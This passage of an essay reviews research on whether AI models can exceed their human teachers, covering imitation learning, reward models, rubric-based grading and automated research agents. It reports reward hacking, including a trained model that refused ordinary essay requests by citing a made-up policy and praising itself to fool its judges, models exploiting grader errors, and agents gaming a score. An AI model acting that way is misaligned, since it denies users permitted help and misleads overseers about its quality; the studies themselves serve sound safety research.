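Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to compare, the players it was trained on chose more similar moves than the weaker groups did. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes. On this account, 1,500 players mostly lack the same knowledge that stronger players have, so a vote among them can't supply it. The explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only three models and a measure of diversity that leaves out most middle-game positions.

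The experiment shows that a system trained to imitate people can outperform them, which many people would have thought impossible. It is much weaker evidence of superhuman ability in the ordinary sense, because a rating of 1,500 is far below that of a master. Zhang and colleagues caution that they saw the system remove errors but found no sign of solutions that a human expert could not have devised.

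### Pooling what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to people with different knowledge. Its three modes of transcendence (denoising, selection and generalisation) roughly match Cunningham's noise, specialisation and interpolation. In its test, simulated experts wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places, often getting the facts wrong, and language models learned from these paragraphs. The facts were invented, so the models could not have learned them anywhere else.

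To test denoising, the researchers gave each expert the truth about a random 20 per cent of the facts and false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always chose the likeliest answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, it was right only about as often as a single expert. About 20 experts knew the truth about a typical fact, while the other 80 held many different false beliefs, so the truth could still be the most common answer.

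People tend to make the same mistakes. For example, most people who get the capital of Australia wrong will say Sydney. Abreu and colleagues propose that selection can correct such shared misconceptions. If the people who know about a subject also write most of the text about it, their answers can outweigh the popular mistake.

In the selection experiment, an expert who was right about a share s of a topic wrote down each fact about it with probability αs + (1 − α), so a higher α meant that experts kept more closely to the topics they knew. An expert who was right about 5 per cent of a topic stated 5 per cent of his beliefs about it when α was 1, but 24 per cent when α was 0.8 (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2), nearly all of them wrong. The model became more accurate as α rose towards 1. With enough experts who mostly kept to their subjects, it became almost perfect, even when each expert knew just 1 per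 cent of the facts.

The prospects are better for subjects such as hydrology, where amateurs rarely publish, than for politics, management and morals, where many non-experts publish their views. A model can still learn to tell a careful policy analysis from an angry comment, because the two read differently. But this helps only if good judgement goes with a recognisable way of writing, and confident, polished writers sometimes have poor judgement.

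Generalisation was the hardest mode. The questions required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. For example, one expert might know which town an author was born in, and another which river runs through it. After training that included 80,000 examples of two-step facts known to individual experts, the model answered 34 per cent of the new questions correctly, while guessing from which words tend to occur together would have scored 20 per cent. When the model could write down the intermediate step first, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the step turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knows each half of the answer. Their framework does not cover the discovery of a skill that nobody has.

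### Errors that everyone shares

A majority vote on a yes-or-no question improves on individual judgement when the voters are right more often than not and their errors are independent. If three independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, because the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216 and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. With eleven such judges the figure rises to 75.3 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting makes the result worse, and the majority of eleven is right just 24.7 per cent of the time.

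If all the judges hold the same misconception, they give the same wrong answer, however many of them there are. In most real cases, judges share some errors but not others. Suppose that everyone is wrong about the same 20 per cent of the questions, and that each judge is independently right about 75 per cent of the rest. Each judge is then right 60 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.75), so individual scores alone would not distinguish this group from the one in the first example. But adding more judges can never take this group past 80 per cent.

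The same limit applies to Goldberg's formulas. He quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about how much some piece of information matters, a formula that imitates them will be wrong too. If a clinician gives a test score too much weight on average, a formula based on his judgements will give it too much weight in every case.

Open-ended advice creates another difficulty, because a language model chooses words one after another rather than counting opinions. For example, 40 per cent of the advisers a model learns from might favour a merger and begin their answers with "Yes", while the other 60 per cent oppose it, half beginning with "No" and half with "Wait". At a temperature close to zero, the model starts with "Yes", the most likely first word, and goes on to recommend the merger even though most of the advisers opposed it. Chess largely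 avoids this problem because players write a given move in the same way. Developers can get closer to a true vote by generating many complete answers and counting how many recommend each course, but a person or program then has to decide which answers amount to the same recommendation.

### How far imitation can go

Imitation can reach Cunningham's weak grade, since removing noise is enough to beat the average person. It can reach the medium grade by predicting the experts' averaged answer, because he counts a tie as superhuman. A tie would be valuable, since few patients can consult 29 clinicians. The chess models reached the strong grade by beating the best players they had learned from, and so did Goldberg's best formula.

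The super-strong grade compares a system with whoever is best on each question. Cunningham concludes that removing noise and combining specialists are not enough to reach it, and that a system would need interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. The two-step questions are a small example of interpolation, since the model answered many that none of its simulated teachers could. But those questions had factual answers, and each answer followed directly from two things that somebody had written down.

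Better teachers are also harder to exceed. Beating chess players rated 1,000 is much easier than beating grandmasters, and the teachers of a language model trained on nearly everything written include the best strategists and doctors. The model can outdo them by removing noise only if the leading experts in a field make different mistakes. These experts often attended the same universities, read the same journals and trained one another, so their mistakes may be similar, which would put them closer to the 1,500-rated players than to the beginners.

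A system can sometimes correct an error that all its teachers share. Physicists still believed in the aether after their journals had published Michelson and Morley's results. A system with better priors might have drawn the right conclusion from these measurements before the physicists did. But it would have had to trust the data over its teachers' opinions, and imitation learning alone gives it no reason to do so when asked what light travels through.

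There may be no measurements to trust on ethical questions. Some historical writing records what slavery did to people, and a system could learn from that, but reaching a verdict from those facts takes human judgement. Aristotle mentions contemporaries who thought slavery was against nature, so the right answer was available in his day, but as a minority opinion. A system trained on the writings of his time and set to a low temperature would have defended slavery more consistently than the Greeks did.

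## Can reinforcement learning improve judgement without an answer key?

Reinforcement learning can reward an answer that none of a system's human teachers would have given, so it could let the system do more than imitate them. But something has to score each attempt. In matters of judgement, no proof checker or unit test can score an answer, so developers train or instruct another model to act as the judge.

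### Learning from comparisons

The usual judge is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard formula, if it gives answer A a score of a and answer B a score of b,

P(people prefer A) = 1/(1 + e^(b − a))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. When they choose B, training narrows the gap between the two scores. Once trained, the reward model can score far more answers than people could read, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

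This could make a system better than the people who judge it, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, as Cunningham's editor finds with opening paragraphs. Suppose a model writes an excellent opening once in twenty attempts. A batch of twenty then has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the judge picks it out, training makes similar openings more common, and the model can learn to write them regularly.

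Judging loses this advantage when an answer's faults appear only later. For example, a reward model trained on experts' first reviews of AI-generated research ideas would have learned to favour proposals that turned out worse than they sounded.

Training also reinforces answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured this by using one model as the gold standard, in place of people, and training other reward models to predict its judgements. As a system trained against one of these imitations, its score from the imitation kept rising, while its score from the gold standard rose at first and then fell. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with human judges. Training on human feedback made their models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct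 more often.

### Rewards from a rubric

A reward model gives a single number and no reasons. Many developers instead now have a model grade each answer against a rubric specific to the question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of rubrics to assessment in education.

Doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test based on 5,000 medical conversations. Expert time is expensive, so language models now write many of the rubrics for training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several leading models propose criteria for each question and then merged the proposals into one list.

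The grader reads the question, the answer and the criteria, and says whether the answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

R = [Σ₊ w × g + Σ₋ |w| × (1 − g)] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as applying to the answer and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, which describe good features, and Σ₋ sums over those with negative weights, which describe faults. The denominator covers all the criteria, so R always lies between 0 and 1.

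Suppose a patient asks about a sudden, severe headache. The rubric gives +5 for advising emergency care, +3 for naming two warning signs and −2 for recommending a drug dose the patient didn't ask for. An answer that advises emergency care, names only one warning sign and recommends no dose scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the grader mistakenly counts one warning sign as two, the same answer scores 1.0, although it tells the patient nothing more.

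Even one such mistake can strongly affect training. Suppose seven of eight attempts score 0.7 and the eighth fools the grader and scores 1.0. The method from *DeepSeekMath* then gives the eighth attempt a boost of +2.65, the same as it would give a single correct proof among eight attempts.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) instead subtracts the weights of any faults from the weights of the good features, divides by the total of the positive weights alone, and sets negative results to 0.

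| Answer | Formula of Mahmoud and colleagues | Formula of Rao and Callison-Burch |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care, one warning sign | 0.7 | 0.625 |
| The same, but the grader counts two signs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Emergency care, one sign, unrequested dose | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Blank page | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only an unrequested dose | 0 | 0 |

A blank page earns 0.2 under the first formula because it commits no faults. This makes little difference to training that compares attempts at the same question. For any one rubric, each formula rescales the other, and subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Training differs only when the second formula cuts off a negative score, as in the last row, where a harmful answer gets the same reward as an empty one.

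Both formulas let an answer make up for a serious omission by meeting other criteria. Under the first, an answer that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care could still score (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Yu and colleagues prevent this by marking some criteria as essential and giving zero reward to any answer that fails one of them.

Where possible, they also avoid leaving decisions to the grader. If a criterion requires a particular time or number, a model only extracts the value from the answer, and an ordinary program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. Other criteria still depend on a model's judgement.

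A grading model's opinion is often wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 819 decisions about students' chemistry answers. It agreed with the human markers on 78.0 per cent of them, or 80.7 per cent after seeing five marked examples. In another test, on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, it identified 70 per cent of the replies labelled too short but only 14 per cent of those labelled too long. Training a model against this grader would do little to discourage long replies.

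### What the training gained

Most of the 2026 experiments report gains, which are generally modest. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model trained once with an ordinary reward model and once with rubrics. Yu and colleagues compared rubrics with verifiable rewards on questions about images, using three training datasets. The other two experiments in the table compare a model before and after training.

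| Experiment | Test | Without rubric rewards | With rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch | 81 requests with detailed instructions | 0.756 | 0.795 |
| Jia and colleagues | average of five public tests | 68.4 | 71.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | average of 15 image tests | 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 | 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, with a strong grader | HealthBench | 0.214 | 0.316 |

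None of these figures comes from people who rated the trained models' answers, or from what happened to anyone who relied on them.

The score in the first row came from the grader that had supplied the rewards. It covers the same 81 requests that Rao and Callison-Burch had used to pick the best of ten versions of the model. When a different grader scored fresh answers, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, and a gain of that size could easily have been chance (p = 0.24). A separate test of how well the model followed instructions showed small improvements that could also have been chance.

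In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, most of the gain came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model judges writing. The score on that test rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The other four scores rose by an average of one point, and the score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, fell from 82.2 to 81.2.

Yu's result has the best independent support, since most of the image tests have correct answers that did not come from the rubrics. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about matters of judgement, which have no clear right answer. It shows that partial credit for the right intermediate steps can help a model reach a correct answer.

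HealthBench is closer to real advice, and the doctors who wrote its criteria had no part in the training. But a model still grades the answers against a rubric, so a higher score could mean that the trained model gives better medical advice or that it has become better at satisfying rubrics in general. Results from Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement was in satisfying rubrics.

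### Where the scores parted

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel never supplied rewards, so the model could not learn the panel's weaknesses.

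At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit were rejected by all three panel members. If the model had just begun to earn credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three members rejected only the one worth 3, the share would be 30 per cent.

| | Weak grader, medicine | Weak grader, science | Strong grader, medicine | Strong grader, science |
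|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| New credit the panel rejected | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −1.65 | −0.95 | −0.31 |

With the weak grader, the reward rose almost to the end of training, but the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. The HealthBench score also rose, from 0.214 to 0.293, and then fell to 0.277. With the strong grader, the reward and the panel's score rose together. Larger models trained with the weak grader earned higher scores from the panel, but the share of new credit that the panel rejected grew just as much, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

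The researchers sorted 53,447 of the rejected credits by cause. In 36 per cent, the grader had accepted part of a requirement as the whole, as in the example of the warning signs. In 35 per cent, it had credited something the answer only implied, and in 29 per cent it had accepted a related point instead of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

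The panel could also be wrong. When the researchers compared the graders with medical and science experts on another set of answers, the panel members did clearly better than the weak grader but hardly better than the strong one. So there is good evidence that the model exploited the weak grader, but the 15 to 28 per cent of new credit that the panel rejected in the other two runs may partly reflect the panel's own mistakes.

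A more serious problem appeared even when the grading was accurate. The three panel members compared the original model with the medical model trained using the strong grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged the answers without them.

Without the rubrics, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete (5.63 out of 7, up from 4.56) but less accurate (4.00, down from 4.85) and much less concise (2.80, down from 5.71). The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

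The rubrics encouraged this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9 per cent rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults, and no criterion had a negative weight. Suppose a model adds a sentence with a 30 per cent chance of meeting a criterion worth 3 points and a 20 per cent chance of being false. If no criterion covers the false claim, the sentence adds 0.9 points on average, and the answer loses no points if the sentence is false.

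It is easy to list what a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer could mislead. More criteria about accuracy would presumably help, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this. They also have only correlational evidence that the balance of the rubrics made the answers longer and less accurate.

The comparison without rubrics was not entirely neutral, because the judges were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalises the style that the training had encouraged. No doctors read the answers, though a few could have settled which model was better.

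### Training against a judge that reasons

A judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it should be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a design based on Gao's. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. The researchers then trained three language models using the judges' scores as the reward.

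The judges that answered immediately failed in the same way as Gao's reward models. Models trained against these judges eventually received nearly perfect scores from them, but their scores from the gold standard collapsed. Using larger judges only delayed the collapse. Giving a judge rubrics written by the gold standard increased its agreement with the gold standard, but did not prevent the collapse.

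Models trained against reasoning judges also scored very well with the gold standard. Their scores rose slowly at first, then jumped after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. The researchers read one model's answers and found that it had stopped helping people. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, claimed that a policy prohibited such essays, and then praised its own refusal. It did much the same in more than 100 answers that the researchers checked. Both the judge it had trained against and the gold standard scored such answers highly.

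The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn against this trick, but it still worked. It also worked on a judge the model had not encountered in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used test in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the model beat the standard opponent about 90 per cent of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5, a far more capable system.

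The judges' accuracy before training would not have predicted these results. On a fixed set of answers, a large judge that scored immediately agreed with the gold standard slightly better than a small reasoning judge did (88 against 86, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet models trained with the large judge scored poorly on the gold standard, while those trained with the small one scored very well. A test on ordinary answers can't show how a judge will score the strange ones that models eventually find during training.

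The reasoning judges worked in this way only if they had learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning. Those that had learned only from its scores led to the usual collapse. The imitators may have picked up the gold standard's weaknesses along with its skill, so that both overrated the same answers. If so, checking one model's judgement with a similar model gives little protection. The models on Mahmoud's panel came from three companies, which should help, but they may have learned from much of the same text.

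These judges were far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and better ones might recognize a fake policy. The experiment still shows that a model can fool a judge much more capable than itself. For this to happen, training only has to produce one kind of answer that the judge gets wrong.

### Do rubrics only pass on what experts know?

Sceptics argue that a system trained with rubrics will stop improving near the level of the people or models that wrote them. Nearly half the weight in Mahmoud's medical rubrics was for stating particular facts, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Such criteria amount to an answer key, and a model can learn from them only what the writer already knew.

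One of Mahmoud's side experiments supports this view. When the researchers showed the untrained model the criteria along with each medical question, the panel scored its answers 0.75 on average. Without the criteria, the model scored 0.25, and training with the weak grader never raised this above 0.38. This suggests that the model could already write most of what the criteria required, and that its main weakness was in choosing what to include. Training improved that choice somewhat, but much less than showing the model the criteria did.

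A fixed rubric also has a maximum score, so training stops helping once every attempt reaches it. If one of those attempts contains an insight the rubric's writer never thought of, it earns no extra credit. A physicist writing a rubric in 1880 on what light travels through would have given the points to the aether, which physicists later rejected.

Even if this argument is right, a system could still beat individual experts. A rubric can combine the knowledge of several specialists, and a grader can apply it to every answer without getting tired, which also helped Goldberg's formulas. Rubrics might well produce an adviser better than the average doctor, and possibly better than any one of the doctors who wrote the criteria, even if everything in them was already known to at least one of those doctors.

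The more optimistic view is that the criteria can improve as the system does. Jia and colleagues have the judge identify how each pair of answers differs, then write new criteria for comparing them. If only one answer mentions that a merger would trigger a competition inquiry, the judge can add a criterion about legal risk, even if nobody thought of it beforehand. The judge then scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average. If the first answer is slightly better on a criterion with weight 5, much worse on one with weight 3 and equal on one with weight 2, its score is (5 − 6 + 0)/10 = −0.1 and it narrowly loses.

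The judge follows a general guideline for choosing criteria, which a search process improved by adding, deleting and changing rules. On one test of judging, the revised guideline raised accuracy from 85.4 to 90.7 per cent. When the judge had to write its criteria before seeing the answers, accuracy was only 86.2 per cent. More capable models were generally better judges, which suggests that judges will improve as models do.

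In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also train the model that writes the criteria. This model writes a rubric for each question, and a second model, the judge, uses the rubric to choose between two answers. The reward is 1 if the choice matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise. The researchers train the judge while the rubric writer stays fixed, then swap, because changing both at once makes the training unstable. The trained pair outscored earlier judges by an average of 4.7 per cent on tests of judging, and the paper also reports improvements in the models that learned from the pair.

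Both methods improve the criteria, but improvement here mainly means closer agreement with existing preferences. Jia's search kept the versions of the guideline that best matched human choices on about 2,000 pairs of answers. By this measure, a perfect judge would always predict which answer people will prefer. Training a system against that judge could still produce better answers than people can write, but where people consistently prefer the worse answer, better prediction of their preferences will lead the system to give the worse answer.

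Xu's method does not require the label to be a preference, however. If the label recorded which of two research projects had succeeded, training would reward the rubric writer for criteria that predict success, including any that experts had not thought of. Goldberg's data suggest that this could help, since the formula fitted to the actual diagnoses did better than any formula that imitated a clinician. Judges could also learn from raters who have more time and information than usual, or who have heard two systems debate the answer.

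Such labels are much harder to collect than preferences. The research experiment by Si and colleagues took months and produced only 43 finished projects. A rubric writer that learned from so few cases would probably pick up coincidences in the sample as well as signs of a good idea, and a system trained on its criteria would then learn to exploit those coincidences.

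## Does skill at checkable problems carry over to research and philosophy?

Because finished research projects with known outcomes are scarce, many developers hope that training a model on problems with answers will also improve it at problems without them. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for one version of this hope, which is that the skill will spread to other tasks if developers keep widening the range of mostly checkable ones.

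It is reasonable to hope that skill at checkable problems will carry over to matters of judgement, because proving a theorem and planning a merger both require splitting the problem into parts, trying different approaches and looking for mistakes in one's own work. But a mathematician can use a proof checker to find out when she has failed, while someone planning a merger has to work that out for herself. A model trained on checkable problems could therefore become excellent at responding to failure without learning to recognise it.

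### Three kinds of work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but new data keep ruling out wrong answers and mathematics provides reliable ways to check an argument. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debate, people can only think about a claim and argue over it.

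This classification depends on how people can check an idea, not on how hard it was to think of. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast about 2060 does count, because nobody can look up the answer in time to use it.

Carlsmith thinks conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because people have a poor record of settling its questions. Physicists and biologists have reached agreement on many questions, while disputes in philosophy and politics tend to persist. A developer can't reward good work without being able to recognize it. This is less of a problem if the aim is only to match the best people, since philosophers often agree that a paper is excellent even when they reject its conclusion. That agreement helps less if the developer wants a system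 to reach better conclusions than any philosopher has.

Critics of Carlsmith's three kinds are right that what matters in the end is how easy progress is to verify. They call the kinds a distraction, but the kinds help to predict where checking will be hard, because experiments and formal proof are two of the main things that make progress easy to verify.

The division into three kinds also obscures a difficulty with verification. A researcher can usually check a specific gap that a model identifies in a theory, but she can't confirm that the theory has no gaps without knowing everything that might be missing from it. Even in physics, it is therefore easier to reward a model for the faults it finds than to penalise it for those it misses.

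### Training on one thing and testing another

Chatbots already write well, but this is poor evidence that skill carries over from mathematics. Writing is easy to supervise, so Bowkis and colleagues think models probably learned it from human feedback and AI critiques on similar tasks. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on checkable problems and then measure how its other abilities changed.

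*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. The researchers then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics but with different methods. Versions trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities, while those trained with reinforcement learning did well across subjects.

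This suggests that the method of training matters as well as the subject. But the other subjects included science questions, programming and following instructions, where answers are mostly easy to check. The experiment is good evidence that skill can spread from one kind of checkable problem to another, but much weaker evidence on whether a model that gets better at algebra also gives better advice.

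Training with automatic rewards can harm qualities that no check covers. When DeepSeek trained a model this way, its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, but neither problem lowered its reward. DeepSeek improved its later model partly by starting with examples of readable reasoning.

Developers might do better with a checkable task that closely resembles the one they care about, which Bowkis and colleagues call a training proxy. For example, if developers want a model that can design experiments to reveal whether an AI system is honest, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. To predict well, the model might have to learn what leads AI systems to deceive people, which would also help it design new experiments. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the model will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't measure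 how far the skill has carried over, because they can't reliably score the experiments the model designs.

Carlsmith suggests working upwards in steps. If people can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2 and use the result to estimate how it will do on level 3. This is sensible, but it assumes that the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2. Carlsmith notes that it would also fail if the model deliberately manipulated the results.

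### Learning from a weaker teacher

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation asks whether a capable model can learn from a less capable teacher without copying the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced the approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model plays the part of a human supervisor and labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly. A stronger model then learns from those labels. The usual measure of success is

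performance gap recovered = (S − W)/(C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the accuracy of a strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and C is the strong model's accuracy when it is trained on correct labels instead. If W is 60 per cent, S is 70 and C is 80, the strong model has recovered (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap between W and C.

A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a good deal from earlier training. It may have learned what distinguishes a helpful reply from an unhelpful one, so it only needs the labels to learn which distinction to use. As with imitation learning, consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones. If the teacher always rates longer replies higher, the student may learn to do the same. Burns and colleagues found that strong models consistently outperformed their weak teachers. But on the task closest to advice, predicting which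 chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better methods. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of preferences between chatbot replies, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. In the example above, that improvement would raise the strong model's accuracy from 64.6 to 79.4 per cent.

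The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well the agents did. They could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test, and they reward hacked in several ways. Their best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and programming problems, which is better evidence than the score. Another method worked on the mathematics problems but not the programming ones. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

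Researchers can calculate the gap recovered only if they have correct labels, because both S and C depend on those labels. They can therefore show that a strong model avoids repeating a small model's mistakes, but not that it would avoid repeating ours on a question nobody can answer. People's mistakes may also be more consistent than a small model's, and so easier for a strong model to learn.

### Research with a score to raise

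The same kind of agent has also worked on a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller language models, including deception and agreeing with users' mistakes. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

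For each problem, three to five published tests measured the bad behaviour. The researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed on each test, then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which favoured methods that worked on every test. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored (0.5 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/3) = 0, although the ordinary average would be 33 per cent.

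On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. But when agents tried to raise the score on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A model may need several measures of honesty to learn something like honesty, and people had to choose those measures.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

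The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest of 150 scores would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, while the highest of four, roughly the number of human ideas per problem, would be only about one too high.

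Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human experts' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The experts' ideas did not measurably improve the results, even though choosing where to start is a large part of what scientists call research taste.

One explanation is that taste matters less when someone can test many ideas. If one idea in 50 works, someone who can try 150 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does, while someone who can try only three has a 6 per cent chance and so needs to choose well. Wen and colleagues similarly question whether research needs taste or just a diversity of ideas, if only the final results count. In their experiment, agents that each started from a different broad direction did much better than agents left to themselves, which soon converged on a few directions.

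### Research with no score to raise

Most research questions don't come with a program that can score 150 attempts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on two such questions. Each came from a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it expects.

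An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own model use, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

| | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
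| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every technical fault themselves, so engineering was not the problem. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents also started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' early ideas.

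They went wrong when they had problems with those ideas. In the tables project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model on small or artificial data, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the reviewers, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both projects ended with more than half the money for model use unspent.

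The agents sent drafts to other AI systems for review, and the main AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. In its final reports, it listed many of the faults that the human experts also found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again.

This suggests that models may be better at recognising weak research than at producing strong research. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train better researchers. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right about these two.

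Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different control program, and saw most of the same failures. The new agent found better data but ran out of money in just over two days. The original agents had six days, much less than the months the authors had spent, but they did not use up their budgets, so it is doubtful that more time would have helped.

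### Predicting which idea will work

Kirgis's agents had to exercise many kinds of judgement at once. Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues studied just one of them in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They collected pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for the same task, and asked which had performed better on a set of tests, using the recorded experimental results as the correct answers.

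OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models at mathematics and programming, did no better than guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and gave it a program that searched for related papers. This system chose correctly for 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs. On a set of language-processing ideas that 25 human experts also judged, it scored 64.4 per cent and the experts 48.9 per cent.

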